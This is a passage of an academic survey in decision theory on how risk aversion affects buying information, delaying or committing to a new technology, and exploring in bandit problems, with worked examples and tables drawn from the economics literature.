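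Cabrales and colleagues call one investor uniformly less risk averse than another if her absolute risk aversion at any wealth is no higher than the other's at any wealth. They prove that this holds exactly when she would buy any information the other would buy, whatever wealth each has. To see why the less risk-averse investor buys whenever the other does, suppose the more risk-averse investor buys the information and then invests optimally. Together, these steps are a gamble that she prefers to keeping her money. The less risk-averse investor would accept the same gamble, and may do better by investing differently.

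The theorem leads to an index of how attractive an information purchase is, equal to the absolute risk aversion of the CARA investor who is just willing to make it. If two states are equally likely and a signal is correct with probability β, the index for a purchase at price μ is

−(1/μ)·ln(2√(β(1 − β))).

For a signal that is 80% accurate and costs 10, the index is 0.022. Investors whose risk aversion is always below 0.022 buy the signal, and those whose risk aversion is always above it do not. Halving the price doubles the index. As the accuracy β approaches 1, the index grows without limit, because an investor can stake any amount on a state she knows will occur. Real investors face limits on borrowing and move prices when they trade, so the index is more plausible for weak signals than for nearly certain ones.

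The conclusion also depends on investors having no attractive gamble before they get information. Cabrales and colleagues illustrate this with an asset that costs $1 and pays $10 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. A CARA investor can pay $0.50 to learn the result before deciding whether to invest. She invests without the information if her coefficient of absolute risk aversion, a, is below about 0.23, buys the information if a is between 0.23 and 4.6, and does neither if a is higher. Information has insurance value again here because the stake is fixed and the asset is favourable.

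More recent work on portfolios supports the negative relationship between risk aversion and demand for information. In *Optimal information acquisition for eliminating estimation risk* (2024), investors can gather information to reduce their uncertainty about the market, at a cost that rises with the amount they gather. Less risk-averse investors gather more under both CARA and CRRA utility.

*The Value of Information* (Kadan and Manela, 2026) estimates the trading profits of informed investors in US shares from the losses of the people who trade with them. Between 2003 and 2024, these profits came to about 0.04% of the market's total value per year, while investors paid about 0.50% in fees for active management. Risk-averse investors would generally pay less than the expected profit for the information, which makes the fees even harder to explain. Information could be worth more than its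 expected profit if it paid off mainly when investors were short of money, but this effect would have to multiply its value more than tenfold to account for the fees.

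## When does a risk-averse decision-maker investigate longer before committing?

People considering a risky commitment can often investigate more than once. For example, a farmer thinking of switching to a new variety of soybeans can plant a test plot this year, then switch, give up, or pay for another test plot next year. Risk aversion makes people quicker to give up and usually slower to commit, so a risk-averse person tends to investigate longer when the evidence is good and stop sooner when it is bad.

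Risk aversion affects when a person gives up more predictably than when she commits. A more risk-averse person never gives up later than a less risk-averse one, since giving up leaves her with a sure thing, as accepting a permanent job does. But she sometimes commits sooner, even though committing leaves her with a gamble.

### Adopt, reject or wait

McCardle (1985), in *Information Acquisition and the Adoption of New Technology*, posed the problem for a firm that does not know how profitable a new technology will be. Ulu and Smith (2009), in *Uncertainty, Information Acquisition, and Technology Adoption*, allowed for much more general beliefs and signals but kept the decision-maker risk neutral. Smith and Ulu (2017), in *Risk Aversion, Information Acquisition, and Technology Adoption*, modeled a decision-maker with a concave utility function.

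In their model, the technology brings an uncertain benefit θ, net of its price, which may be negative. The decision-maker has wealth w, beliefs π about θ, and k periods left. In each period she can adopt the technology, reject it for good, or pay c for a signal, such as another review. Her expected utility from the best plan is

U_k(w, π) = max{E[u(w + θ)], u(w), E[U_(k−1)(w − c, π')]}.

The three terms are the values of adopting, rejecting and waiting. π' is her beliefs after she updates on the signal by Bayes' rule. If she reaches the deadline without adopting, she keeps her remaining wealth, so U_0(w, π) = u(w). Utility applies to final wealth after costs.

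In Smith and Ulu's main example, the technology's benefit is θ = p − 0.5, where p is an unknown probability. Each signal costs 0.01 and is positive with probability p. The decision-maker starts with 1.06 in wealth, so the worst possible technology would cost her almost half of it. Her initial beliefs about p follow a beta distribution with parameters 2.25 and 1.75. A positive signal adds 1 to the first parameter, and a negative signal adds 1 to the second. The expected benefit is the first parameter divided by the sum of the two, minus 0.5, so it starts at 0.0625.

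Suppose the signals are negative, positive, negative, positive, negative and negative. After each signal in turn, the expected benefit is −0.05, 0.04, −0.04, 0.03, −0.03 and −0.075. A risk-neutral person pays for all six signals and then rejects the technology. Someone with CRRA utility and a risk-aversion coefficient of 6 rejects it after the first negative signal.

When the evidence is favourable, a risk-averse person investigates longer than a risk-neutral one. After six signals, a risk-neutral person adopts if the expected benefit is above about 0.03 and rejects if it is below about −0.03. These thresholds converge towards zero as evidence accumulates, because each further signal changes her beliefs less. With the same amount of evidence and 1.00 of wealth left, a risk-averse person would need an expected benefit of about 0.07 to prefer adopting to rejecting, even if she could buy no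 more signals. Since she can buy more, her adoption threshold is higher still. Ulu and Smith mention an earlier model by Chatterjee and Eliashberg in which risk-averse consumers adopt as soon as their certainty equivalent is positive. They adopt too early because they ignore that they could learn more first.

### Why she gives up sooner

Smith and Ulu prove that if one person should reject the technology, any more risk-averse person with the same beliefs and wealth should reject it too. This is because rejecting gives a sure amount, while adopting and waiting are both gambles. The same reasoning underlies Bäuerle and Rieder's stopping theorem, which also covers people who learn as they go.

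By Jensen's inequality, both adopting and waiting are worth less to a more risk-averse person. The inequality does not determine which value falls further, so we cannot use it to determine when she adopts.

### Why she usually commits later

Suppose a person can pay 20 to learn the result of the gamble that wins or loses 100 before deciding whether to take it. She rejects the gamble without paying if she is nearly sure to lose, accepts it without paying if she is nearly sure to win, and pays to learn the result in between. The table gives both thresholds, the probabilities of winning at which a person with CARA utility changes her choice.

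| Absolute risk aversion a | Coin flip for 100 or nothing | Rejects at once below | Accepts at once above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk neutral) | 50.0 | 20.0% | 80.0% |
| 0.002 | 47.5 | 21.6% | 84.4% |
| 0.01 | 38.0 | 28.7% | 94.8% |
| 0.05 | 13.7 | 63.6% | 99.99% |

Both thresholds rise with risk aversion. At a 25% chance of winning, the risk-neutral person investigates and the person with a = 0.01 declines without investigating. At 90%, the risk-neutral person accepts without investigating, while the other pays for the information first. So neither person investigates in every case where the other does. The range of probabilities at which a person investigates widens from 60 to 66 percentage points as a rises from 0 to 0.01, then shrinks to 36 at a = 0.05.

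Smith and Ulu prove a general version of the second effect for CARA utility. If a CARA decision-maker should adopt the technology, so should a risk-neutral one with the same beliefs. A CARA decision-maker therefore never adopts when a risk-neutral one would strictly prefer to keep investigating. The theorem assumes that signals have the monotone likelihood ratio property, meaning that a more favourable signal is relatively more likely when the technology is better.

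The proof, in the article's *Online Appendix* (2022), compares waiting with a plan to pay for the signal and then adopt regardless of the result. Under CARA, that plan is worth exactly c less than adopting at once. Waiting improves on the plan because the decision-maker can choose not to adopt after seeing the signal. This option acts as insurance because it is worth most after bad signals, when adopting would be worst. If the insurance is worth at least c to a risk-neutral person, it is also worth at least c to someone with CARA utility. The proof extends this reasoning to many signals by working backwards from the deadline.

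### When the fee could ruin her

The result does not hold for every concave utility function. In Smith and Ulu's counterexample, the decision-maker has logarithmic utility and wealth of 23.002. The technology has three possible outcomes, and she can buy one signal for 3.

| Outcome | Probability | Chance of a positive signal |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| −10.55 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| +25 | 0.57 | 0.86 |

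If she adopts at once, she ends up with 3.002, 12.452 or 48.002, and her expected utility is

0.08·ln 3.002 + 0.35·ln 12.452 + 0.57·ln 48.002 = 3.177.

If she waits, she should adopt after a positive signal and reject after a negative one. This reduces her chance of losing 20 from 8% to 1.8%. But if she does lose 20 after paying the fee, she has only 0.002 left instead of 3.002, and her log utility is −6.2 instead of 1.1. Waiting gives her an expected utility of 3.171, slightly less than adopting at once but more than rejecting at once, which gives 3.136.

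If her utility is instead ln(1 + w), she is less risk averse at every level of wealth, and ending up with 0.002 is no longer disastrous for her, so she prefers to wait. The next table shows each person's expected utility as a certainty equivalent, measured as a gain over rejecting at once.

| Utility | Adopting at once | Waiting for the signal |
|---|---|---|
| w (risk neutral) | **8.96** | 8.05 |
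| ln(1 + w) | 1.51 | **3.64** |
| ln w | **0.98** | 0.83 |

The risk-neutral person adopts at once because the signal costs 3 and saves her only 2.10 on average. The person with utility ln(1 + w) buys the signal to protect against the two losses. The most risk-averse of the three also adopts at once, because the signal cannot rule out the larger loss, and paying for it would make that loss ruinous.

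With a small change to the numbers, a risk-averse person adopts at once while a risk-neutral one investigates. Suppose the signal costs 2 and initial wealth is exactly 22. For the risk-neutral person, investigating is now worth 9.05, compared with 8.96 for adopting at once. The person with logarithmic utility could be left with nothing if she paid for the signal and then adopted, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. She would have to reject the technology whatever the signal showed, so paying for the signal would be pointless. She adopts at once because that gives her an expected utility of 3.103, compared with 3.091 for rejecting.

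These examples depend on a utility function that falls steeply near zero wealth, but Smith and Ulu show that limiting how risk averse people can be would not remove the problem. Suppose one person is indifferent between investigating and adopting immediately, and prefers both to rejecting. A second person has the same utility function, except that she assigns a lower utility to the worst outcome, which can occur only if she pays for the signal and the technology still fails. She is more risk averse than the first person, yet she strictly prefers to adopt without investigating.

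### Two people with CARA utility

Comparing two CARA decision-makers can also give a surprising result, even though wealth does not affect their choices. In an example from the *Online Appendix*, a technology gains 70 with probability 0.95 and loses 1 with probability 0.05. A signal costs 0.05. It is always positive for a good technology, but it is negative for only one in ten of the bad ones. The best choice changes three times as absolute risk aversion rises:

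| Absolute risk aversion a | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.04 | Adopt |
| About 0.04 to 1.7 | Wait for the signal |
| About 1.7 to 3.0 | Adopt |
| Above about 3.0 | Reject |

A nearly risk-neutral person does not buy the signal because it prevents a loss of 1 only once in 200 cases, which is worth 0.005 on average. A more risk-averse person buys it because she cares much more about avoiding that loss than about slightly reducing a gain of 70. At still higher levels of risk aversion, she worries most about the nine in ten bad technologies that the signal misses, because paying for the signal would raise her loss on those from 1 to 1.05. At a = 2, this increase raises the disutility of the loss by about 10.5%, which outweighs the benefit of avoiding one loss in ten.

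This pattern is consistent with the theorem about CARA and risk-neutral decision-makers, because the risk-neutral person also adopts here. But it means that greater risk aversion can shorten an investigation even when the person still adopts. A signal that identified every bad technology would not have this effect, since anyone who bought it would never both pay the fee and suffer the loss. Hilton's negative result about the value of information therefore also holds for repeated investigation, but only for the choice between adopting and waiting.

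### When better prospects lead to more investigation

Good news about a technology brings a risk-neutral decision-maker closer to adopting it, provided that "good news" is defined the right way. Ulu and Smith found that moving probability from worse outcomes to better ones is not enough to guarantee this. Improving a bad technology slightly can lead a buyer to spend more on investigating it and to adopt it more often, which can leave her worse off.

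Smith and Ulu use a stricter definition of improved prospects, likelihood-ratio dominance, which requires that the ratio of an outcome's new probability to its old one never fall as outcomes get better. When prospects improve in this way, a risk-neutral person who would adopt a technology under the old beliefs also adopts it under the new ones. Smith and Ulu show that part of this result holds for every increasing utility function: an improvement in prospects never makes a person reject a technology she would otherwise have adopted or investigated.

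However, an improvement can move a risk-averse person from adopting to investigating. In the near-ruin example with a fee of 3, suppose she learns that a loss of 20 is impossible. The probabilities of the other two outcomes rise to 0.38 and 0.62. The ratios of new to old probabilities are 0, 1.086 and 1.088, so her prospects have improved. Her expected utility is now 3.358 if she adopts at once and 3.363 if she waits. The signal is worth buying because she can now lose at most 13.55, including the fee, whereas she could not safely afford it while a loss of 20 was possible.

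Smith and Ulu give a condition that rules this out. The decision-maker must have DARA utility, and her risk tolerance, which is one divided by her absolute risk aversion, must be large enough even in the worst case. If L is the largest possible loss from the technology, and w_0 is the wealth she would have left after paying for a signal in every period, the condition is

risk tolerance at (w_0 − L − c) ≥ L.

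With CRRA utility and a coefficient γ, risk tolerance is wealth divided by γ, so the condition becomes

w_0 − c ≥ (1 + γ)L.

For the person with logarithmic utility, γ is 1 and the worst loss, L, is 20, so she would need at least 40 after paying for signals, but she starts with 23. Smith and Ulu take values of γ between 2 and 10 as typical for individuals. The worst loss must be no more than a third of her wealth after fees if γ is 2, and no more than an eleventh if γ is 10.

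The condition is sufficient but often stricter than necessary. In Smith and Ulu's main example, with a coefficient γ = 6 and a possible loss of 0.5, it would require wealth of at least 3.5. The decision-maker has 1.06, yet better prospects always move her towards adoption. When a signal costs less than 1% of wealth, a calculation for the specific utility function allows losses of up to about 98% of wealth for γ = 2 and 13% for γ = 10. In this model, no such limit is needed for CARA utility, or for any increasing utility function if signals are free or the technology has only two possible outcomes.

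The condition compares one person's choices under different beliefs, so it does not guarantee that a more risk-averse person adopts later than a less risk-averse one.

Smith and Ulu expect most practical decisions to follow the usual pattern. Information about a new car is cheap, and a disappointing car will not ruin someone who can afford it. A farmer's test plot may be expensive, but a poor harvest from a new crop probably would not ruin the farmer. Exceptions are more plausible for an entrepreneur about to invest her life savings, because she might survive the loss from a failed venture but not that loss plus the cost of an expensive investigation.

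### When delay or commitment reduces the risk

So far, waiting has cost only the price of the signal. If the decision-maker also discounts future money, waiting reduces the present value of the technology's benefit or loss. A risk-neutral person has no reason to wait without learning anything, but Smith and Ulu point out that a risk-averse person might, because she may prefer to investigate or adopt later, when less is at stake in present-value terms.

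Committing can also reduce risk, and then a risk-averse person may do it sooner. Miao and Wang (2007), in *Investment, Consumption, and Hedging under Incomplete Markets*, study a landowner who can choose when to build. She does not buy signals. Instead, she watches the value of the finished property rise and fall, and she cannot insure herself against these changes. If she sells the property as soon as she has built it, she receives a known sum and her exposure to the risk ends. With CARA utility, she builds once the sale price reaches approximately

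I + α/r + ½(1/α − γ)σ²,

where I is the construction cost, α the expected rise in the price per period, r the interest rate, γ her absolute risk aversion and σ the volatility of the price. Greater risk aversion lowers this threshold, so she builds earlier. Volatility normally gives an investor a reason to wait, but if γ is greater than 1/α it makes the landowner build sooner.

If she keeps the property and lives on the rent, she still faces risk after building, so risk aversion reduces the value of the finished building as well as the value of waiting. To a first approximation, the two reductions cancel, so risk aversion does not affect when she builds. Miao and Wang's more precise calculation shows that it delays her slightly, because it reduces the value of the building a little more than the value of waiting. *Risk Aversion and Real Options* also finds that risk aversion gives investors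 a reason to delay, for a general class of utility functions.

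## Can risk aversion make someone try an unknown option more?

A driver can take a main road whose travel time she knows, or a back road that may be faster or slower. This is a bandit problem with one safe arm and one unknown arm, and each time she tries the back road she gives up that day's reliable journey. Unlike a farmer who pays for a test plot to get information before taking the risk, the driver gets information by taking the risk.

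Risk aversion makes a person less willing to try an unknown option if the familiar one always pays the same amount. It can make them more willing if the familiar option's payments vary, or if the alternative is another unknown option.

### When the familiar arm pays a sure amount

*Risk Aversion, Road Choice, and the One-Armed Bandit Problem* studies this choice of roads for risk-averse drivers with different information, from those who know the uncertain road's travel time beforehand to those who have to take the road to learn about it. Chancelier, De Lara and de Palma (2009), in *Risk aversion in expected intertemporal discounted utilities bandit problems*, found more generally that a person with more concave utility is more likely to choose the safe arm.

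Kohn and Shavell's tangent argument applies when the safe arm pays the same amount in every period. If one person prefers to stay with the safe arm, a more risk-averse person does too, because she gives more weight to payoffs below the safe one and less to payoffs above it. This holds no matter how much or how quickly they could learn from the unknown arm.

For example, let the safe arm pay 50 per period, and let the unknown arm pay either 100 in every period or nothing ever. One trial settles which. With a discount factor β, a person tries the unknown arm if her probability that it is good exceeds

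(1 − β)u(50) / (u(100) − βu(50)).

With β = 0.9, this cutoff is 9.1% for a risk-neutral person and 19.4% for someone with square-root utility. The risk-averse person requires better odds before she tries the option, even though a single trial would remove all her uncertainty.

### A model with the opposite result

Novák and Willems (2018), in *A Note on Optimal Experimentation under Risk Aversion*, found a case in which the more risk-averse person explores more. The journal version, Keller, Novák and Willems (2018), has the same main result. In their model, a safe arm and an unknown arm pay lump sums at random times. The safe arm pays s once per period on average. The unknown arm pays h an average of λ times per period if it is good and never pays if it is bad. The decision-maker gets utility u(s) or u(h) from each payment, with u(0) = 0, and discounts the future at rate r.

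Let p be her probability that the unknown arm is good. A single payment proves that it is good, and she then stays with it forever. While she waits for a payment, p falls at the rate λp(1 − p).

To find the belief at which she gives up, consider trying the unknown arm for one more instant. Per unit of time, she gives up u(s) and receives pλu(h) on average. There is also a chance, at rate pλ, that a payment arrives and reveals a good arm. Her utility per period then rises from u(s) to λu(h) forever, which is worth (λu(h) − u(s))/r today. At the cutoff the net cost equals this benefit:

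u(s) − pλu(h) = pλ·(λu(h) − u(s))/r.

Looking one instant ahead is enough, because if no payment arrives she becomes more pessimistic and a further trial is even less attractive. Solving for p gives

p* = (r/λ)u(s) / [(r/λ + 1)(λu(h) − u(s)) + (r/λ)u(s)].

The effect of risk aversion is easier to see after dividing through by u(h). With R = u(s)/u(h), the cutoff becomes

p* = rR / [λ(r + λ − R)],

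so the utility function matters only through R, and a higher R means less exploration. Greater risk aversion moves R towards 1, because it makes large and small payments more alike in utility. If h is larger than s, R starts below 1 and rises, and the more risk-averse person explores less. If h is smaller than s, R starts above 1 and falls, and she explores more. If the two payments are equal, risk aversion has no effect.

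The table shows one example of each kind, with r = 1.

| Safe payment s | Unknown arm's payment h | Payments per period if good, λ | Cutoff, u = x | Cutoff, u = √x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.143 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | 0.100 | 0.036 |

In the first example, a risk-neutral person who starts with even odds and sees no payment gives up after 1.8 periods, while a person with square-root utility gives up after 0.7. In the second, the risk-neutral person gives up after 0.27 periods and the person with square-root utility after 0.41.

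Novák and Willems extend the result to teams whose members share what they learn. Team members explore at lower beliefs than they would alone, because one member's discovery helps them all. For a team of two, the cutoffs in the second example fall to 0.056 and 0.019, but the more risk-averse team still explores more. The result also holds if a bad arm pays occasionally.

### Does learning explain the reversal?

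Novák and Willems give two reasons for the reversal. When λ is high, the unknown arm soon reveals its quality, and they argue that a risk-averse person particularly likes this reduction in risk. They also say that she prefers frequent small payments to rare large ones, and that a good unknown arm provides frequent small payments when h is below s. Their abstract gives only the first reason, but the second explains the whole reversal.

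In this model, uncertainty about the arm's quality does not in itself make the decision maker worse off. Utility adds up payment by payment, so for one period an arm that is equally likely to pay 1 at rate 8 or never to pay is exactly as good as an arm known to pay 1 at rate 4, however concave u is. Learning has value only because it lets her choose a better arm.

Fast learning is not enough for the reversal either. If λ stays at 8, the unknown arm reveals its quality as fast as before. But if the payments are swapped, so that s = 1 and h = 4, the cutoffs are 0.004 for the risk-neutral person and 0.007 for the risk-averse one, which means the risk-averse person explores less.

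Learning is not necessary either. Suppose both arms are fully known, and one pays 4 at rate 1 while the other pays 1 at rate 3. The person with square-root utility chooses the second because it gives her 3 units of utility per period instead of 2. She gives up a quarter of her average income to receive smaller, more frequent payments.

The cutoff also depends on how the safe arm divides its payments. In each row of the next table, the safe arm pays an average of 4 per period, and the unknown arm is the one from the second example. The risk-neutral cutoff is 0.100 in every row.

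| Safe arm's payments | Cutoff, u = √x |
|---|---|
| 4, once per period | 0.036 |
| 1, four times per period | 0.100 |
| 0.44, nine times per period | 0.250 |
| 0.25, sixteen times per period | 1.000 |

The reversal disappears when the safe arm's payments are as small as the unknown arm's. In the last row, the risk-averse person gains nothing from the unknown arm even if she is certain it is good and would double her average income.

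These results follow from applying utility to each payment separately, so that four payments of 1 in one afternoon are worth twice as much as a single payment of 4. In *Approximate Optimality and the Risk/Reward Tradeoff in a Class of Bandit Problems*, Chen, Epstein and Zhang (2024) similarly object that discounted utility with a concave function for each stage treats money received at different stages as imperfect substitutes, although in many applications only the total matters.

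We can repeat the second example with utility applied to the total. Let the decision-maker have CARA utility over everything she receives before the problem ends, and let it end at a random time, with an average length of one period. For a risk-neutral person this is equivalent to a discount rate of 1. With absolute risk aversion a, define K_s = 1 − e^(−4a) for the safe arm and K_h = 8(1 − e^(−a)) for a good unknown arm. The same reasoning as before gives

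p* = K_s / {8[1 − e^(−a)(1 + K_s)/(1 + K_h)]}.

If the safe arm instead pays exactly 4 every period, K_s becomes 4a. Because the payments are small, the table measures risk aversion by the certainty equivalent of a coin flip that pays 10 or nothing.

| Absolute risk aversion a | Coin flip for 10 or nothing | Cutoff, safe arm pays 4 at random times | Cutoff, safe arm pays a steady 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
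| 0 (risk neutral) | 5.0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 3.8 | 0.130 | 0.178 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.149 | 0.445 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.140 | 0.718 |

Every risk-averse person in the table explores less than the risk-neutral one, even when the safe arm pays at random times. In the third column, however, the most risk-averse person explores slightly more than the second most risk-averse. At that level of risk aversion, a person cares mostly about receiving at least one payment before the end, and a good unknown arm pays far more often than the safe one. When the safe arm pays a steady income, the cutoff for trying the unknown arm only rises with risk aversion.

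The model may still describe someone who cannot save and spends each payment as it arrives. Risk aversion might lead a salesperson who lives on rare, large commissions to try a job with small daily earnings. But her current job is safe only in that she knows its average pay.

This also resolves the apparent conflict with the theorem of Chancelier and colleagues. Novák and Willems restate the theorem's assumption as the existence of an increasing concave function φ with u_2(s) ≥ φ(u_1(s)) and u_2(h) ≤ φ(u_1(h)), where person 2 is the more risk averse. They conclude that the theorem covers only the case in which h exceeds s. The condition alone does not rule out the other case, since it holds with equality whenever u_2 = φ(u_1). A sure safe payment does rule it out, because if the safe arm pays s every time and a trial of the other arm pays at most h, nobody would try the other arm when h is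 below s.

### Choosing among several unknown arms

With several unknown arms, a person must also decide which to try first. For a risk-neutral person who discounts the future, Gittins and Jones showed in 1974 that she can give each arm an index based only on its own current state and always play the arm with the highest index. As Denardo and colleagues write it, the index is

max over τ of E[X(τ)] / (1 − E[c^τ]),

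where τ is a rule for when to stop playing the arm, X(τ) is the discounted payoff up to that point and c is the discount factor per period. The index allows for the chance to learn, because τ can depend on what the arm pays. An arm that might be excellent can therefore have a high index despite a low average payoff.

If utility applies to each period's payoff, the rule survives with u(x) in place of x. As with Weitzman's boxes, a fixed ranking is also enough if exponential utility applies to the total, and *Risk-Sensitive and Risk-Neutral Multiarmed Bandits* proved this for risk-seeking people as well as risk-averse ones. If playing an arm in state i adds an expected disutility d_i from the chance that everything ends there, and multiplies later disutility by q_i, top priority goes to the state with the highest value of

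(1 − q_i)/d_i.

Unlike a discount factor, q_i can exceed 1, because an arm that is likely to lose money makes every later outcome worse. The theorem excludes arms whose expected utility would be minus infinity if she played them forever.

To rank the remaining states, the decision-maker assumes she will keep playing whenever the top state comes up, adjusts the other figures to match, and picks the best state left. Denardo and colleagues show that she can do this arm by arm, without listing every combination of states.

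Chen and Urgun identify a more general condition for this kind of priority rule. Two equally good ways of starting a project must remain equally good when the same continuation follows both. Then adding a fixed amount to every possible future adds the same amount to the value of the whole, so a single price can represent each project's priority. The certainty equivalent has this property under CARA utility, but not under most other utility functions over total wealth.

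Risk aversion can change which unknown arm she tries first. Suppose two arms, X and Y, each have an even chance of being good. If X is good, it makes payments of 1 at a rate of 8 per period. If Y is good, it makes payments of 12 at a rate of 1 per period. A bad arm pays nothing. The problem again ends at a random time, after one period on average. The table gives each arm's index as the steady income per period that she would find equally attractive.

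| Absolute risk aversion a | Arm X | Arm Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk neutral) | 7.2 | 8.0 |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 3.8 |

The risk-neutral person starts with Y and the risk-averse person starts with X. Risk aversion lowers the index of both arms, so both become less attractive relative to a steady income, but it lowers Y's much more. Someone who watched only how often people try X could conclude that risk aversion encourages exploration.

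### Learning algorithms and known gambles

Computer scientists usually study risk-averse bandits without expected utility. They give each arm a score that combines its average payoff with its risk, and look for an algorithm with low regret, meaning one that loses little compared with always playing the best-scoring arm. Sani, Lazaric and Munos (2013), in *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits*, use a score based on the mean and the variance. They point out that exploration itself adds risk. If one arm always pays 10 and another always pays 8, neither has any variance, but someone who alternates between them receives payoffs with a variance of 1.

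*Asymptotic Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Risk-Averse Bandits with Sub-Gaussian Rewards* (Chang, 2026) covers a broad class of scores, including the average of the worst outcomes and the Sharpe ratio (the mean divided by the standard deviation). The algorithm randomly reweights each arm's past payoffs to produce a plausible distribution, scores that distribution, and plays the arm with the highest score. Arms with few trials have more variable scores, so the algorithm returns to them from time to time.

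Over n rounds, any consistently good algorithm must play an inferior arm at least about (log n)/K times, where K measures how different the arm's payoffs are from payoffs that would make it the best arm. Chang proves that the regret of the algorithm under study matches the resulting lower limit, apart from terms that grow more slowly than log n.

In these models, risk aversion can increase exploration simply by making the options closer in value, or reduce it by moving them further apart. Suppose one arm has a mean of 10 and a variance of 4, another has a mean of 8 and a variance of 1, and the score is the mean minus ρ times the variance. With ρ = 0 the scores are 10 and 8. With ρ = 0.5 they are 8 and 7.5, so the arms are harder to tell apart and the algorithm has to try the inferior one more often. If the arms instead had nearly equal means and very different variances, a concern for risk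 would make them easier to tell apart, and the algorithm would need to try the inferior one less often.

A decision-maker may switch between arms even when she has nothing to learn, and in an experiment this could look like curiosity about the other arm. In the model of Chen and colleagues, she knows every arm's payoff distribution from the start. If she cares about the mean and variance over a long series of plays, she does best to stay with one arm. If she penalises only the shortfalls below the mean, she may do better to switch, because past results change how much she minds the next risk. *A Central Limit Theorem, Loss Aversion and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) also assumes known means, equal for all arms, and finds that someone may reject a risk as a single gamble but welcome it as part of a sequence.

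### What exploration reveals about attitudes to risk

Keller, Novák and Willems warn against inferring risk preferences from choices that also provide information, since someone who takes more risky actions may be more risk averse. This reversal happens only in special cases, such as their second example. But ignoring the value of information can distort estimates of risk preferences even when risk aversion has its usual effect.

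In the first example, the safe arm pays 1 and a good unknown arm pays 4. A person with square-root utility tries the unknown arm until her belief that it is good falls to 0.333. An analyst who ignores the value of learning would assume that both arms then give her the same immediate utility, which means u(1)/u(4) = 0.333. With a power utility function, this implies a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 0.21, but the true value is 0.5. The risk-neutral person, who continues until her belief falls to 0.143, would appear to enjoy risk. The analyst would rank the two people correctly but underestimate the risk aversion of both.

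Novák and Willems suggest that the same problem affects studies of *Deal or No Deal*, a television show in which contestants open cases containing prizes and receive cash offers to stop. Accepting an offer gives a sure sum, so Bäuerle and Rieder's stopping theorem applies, and greater risk aversion should never keep an expected-utility maximiser in the game longer. An analyst who ignored the possibility of better offers later would tend to underestimate contestants' risk aversion but would be unlikely to get its direction wrong.

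Novák and Willems also argue that a risk-averse person might start a business to find out quickly whether she has the talent for it, although economists often assume that entrepreneurs are more tolerant of risk. In Novák and Willems's model, this requires a successful business to pay smaller and more frequent sums than a job. That seems unlikely for most businesses, since a salary is usually steadier. A risk-averse person may still find a business worth trying because she can return to employment if it fails, but a less risk-averse person has the same option.

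Risk aversion is hard to separate from other causes in laboratory experiments. Hudja, in *Essays on Experimental Economics and Innovation*, found that people often gave up on an unknown arm earlier than the theory predicts. A statistical model of their choices supported risk aversion as one of three possible reasons, along with updating beliefs too little and misjudging probabilities. Hudja and Woods (2024), in *Exploration versus exploitation*, also found too little exploration but concluded that risk aversion was probably not the cause, and that people may have had incorrect beliefs about exploration. The safe arm in this kind of experiment pays a sure amount each time, so risk aversion would reduce exploration, which is the direction observed.

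Hudja and Woods (2024) report in *A Short Survey on Bandit Experiments* that when several arms are unknown, people usually make the opposite error and explore too much, choosing arms with lower immediate prospects more often than the theory predicts. An analyst who treated exploration as a measure of risk tolerance could therefore classify people as risk averse in one kind of experiment and risk-seeking in the other.

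## Which effects come from risk aversion, and which from impatience, smoothing, ambiguity or loss aversion?

An unemployed worker may accept an early offer because she dislikes risk, is impatient, dislikes living on a low income for a month, doesn't know what employers pay, or hates paying another application fee. Each can lower her threshold for accepting a wage, so a low threshold is weak evidence of risk aversion.

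### Dislike of risk and dislike of uneven income

When a model adds up the utility of each period's income, the curvature of u represents both a dislike of gambles and a preference for even income over time, which economists call consumption smoothing. Both tastes affect the decision to reject an offer, because rejecting it means a low income this period and an uncertain wage afterwards.

Recursive preferences, which Chen and Urgun trace to work by Kreps and Porteus and by Epstein and Zin, use a separate function for each taste. Let s be the permanent income that the worker considers as good as continuing to search. She first replaces the next draw with its certainty equivalent CE, using a function u for risk. She then combines CE with her current income b, using a function φ for time:

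φ(s) = (1 − β)φ(b) + βφ(CE), where u(CE) = E[u(max(X, s))].

If φ and u are the same function, this is the ordinary expected-utility model. If only u is curved, she dislikes risk but not uneven income, and if only φ is curved, the reverse is true. The table applies the equation to the earlier worker, who receives 40 per period while she searches, draws wages between 0 and 100, and discounts at 5%. Her threshold is 80 if both functions are linear.

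| Curved function | Only u curved (risk) | Only φ curved (smoothing) | Both curved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 79.7 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Logarithm | 79.5 | 77.3 | 76.6 |

Smoothing accounts for about four-fifths of the fall that seemed to come from risk aversion. At a threshold near 80, another period of search is certain to halve her income, while the only risk in the next draw is how much her wage will rise, from 0 to 20.

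Risk-sensitive preferences are a convenient special case in which φ is linear and u is exponential. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) applies them to job search. In the notation used here, with independent offers, an offer of w is worth

v(w) = max{w/(1 − β), b + (β/θ)·ln E[exp(θ·v(X))]}.

The parameter θ controls only her attitude to risk. If θ is negative, the term (1/θ)·ln E[exp(θ·v(X))] is the certainty equivalent for someone with constant absolute risk aversion −θ. As θ approaches zero, the term approaches the average of v(X). If v(X) is certain, the term equals v(X) whatever θ is, so uneven income alone doesn't bother her. A worker who holds an offer of 80 and knows that the next will be 82 is indifferent between accepting it and waiting, as a risk-neutral worker is.

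In the example, a worker's threshold is 79.5 if she would give up an even chance of a permanent wage of 100 or nothing for a certain permanent wage as low as 38. If she is more risk averse and would accept as little as 13.7, her threshold is 77.5.

QuantEcon solves a richer version in which the worker has a 10% chance of losing her job each period and wage offers change gradually. With unemployment income of 1, a discount factor of 0.96 and θ = −1.5, her reservation wage is 1.072. It falls steadily as θ moves from −0.1 to −3, and long-run unemployment falls too. Taking a job is still the safer choice in this model, though it doesn't end all risk.

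When preferences separate risk aversion from the desire for smoothing, a person may pay for news she cannot use. Suppose she will receive either 100 or nothing two periods from now, with equal odds, and has risk-sensitive preferences with θ = −0.01 and a discount rate of 5%. She would pay about 0.48 now to learn the result one period before the payment. An expected-utility maximiser would pay nothing, because the news changes none of her choices. Some apparent exploration could therefore reflect a wish to know the outcome sooner.

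### Impatience

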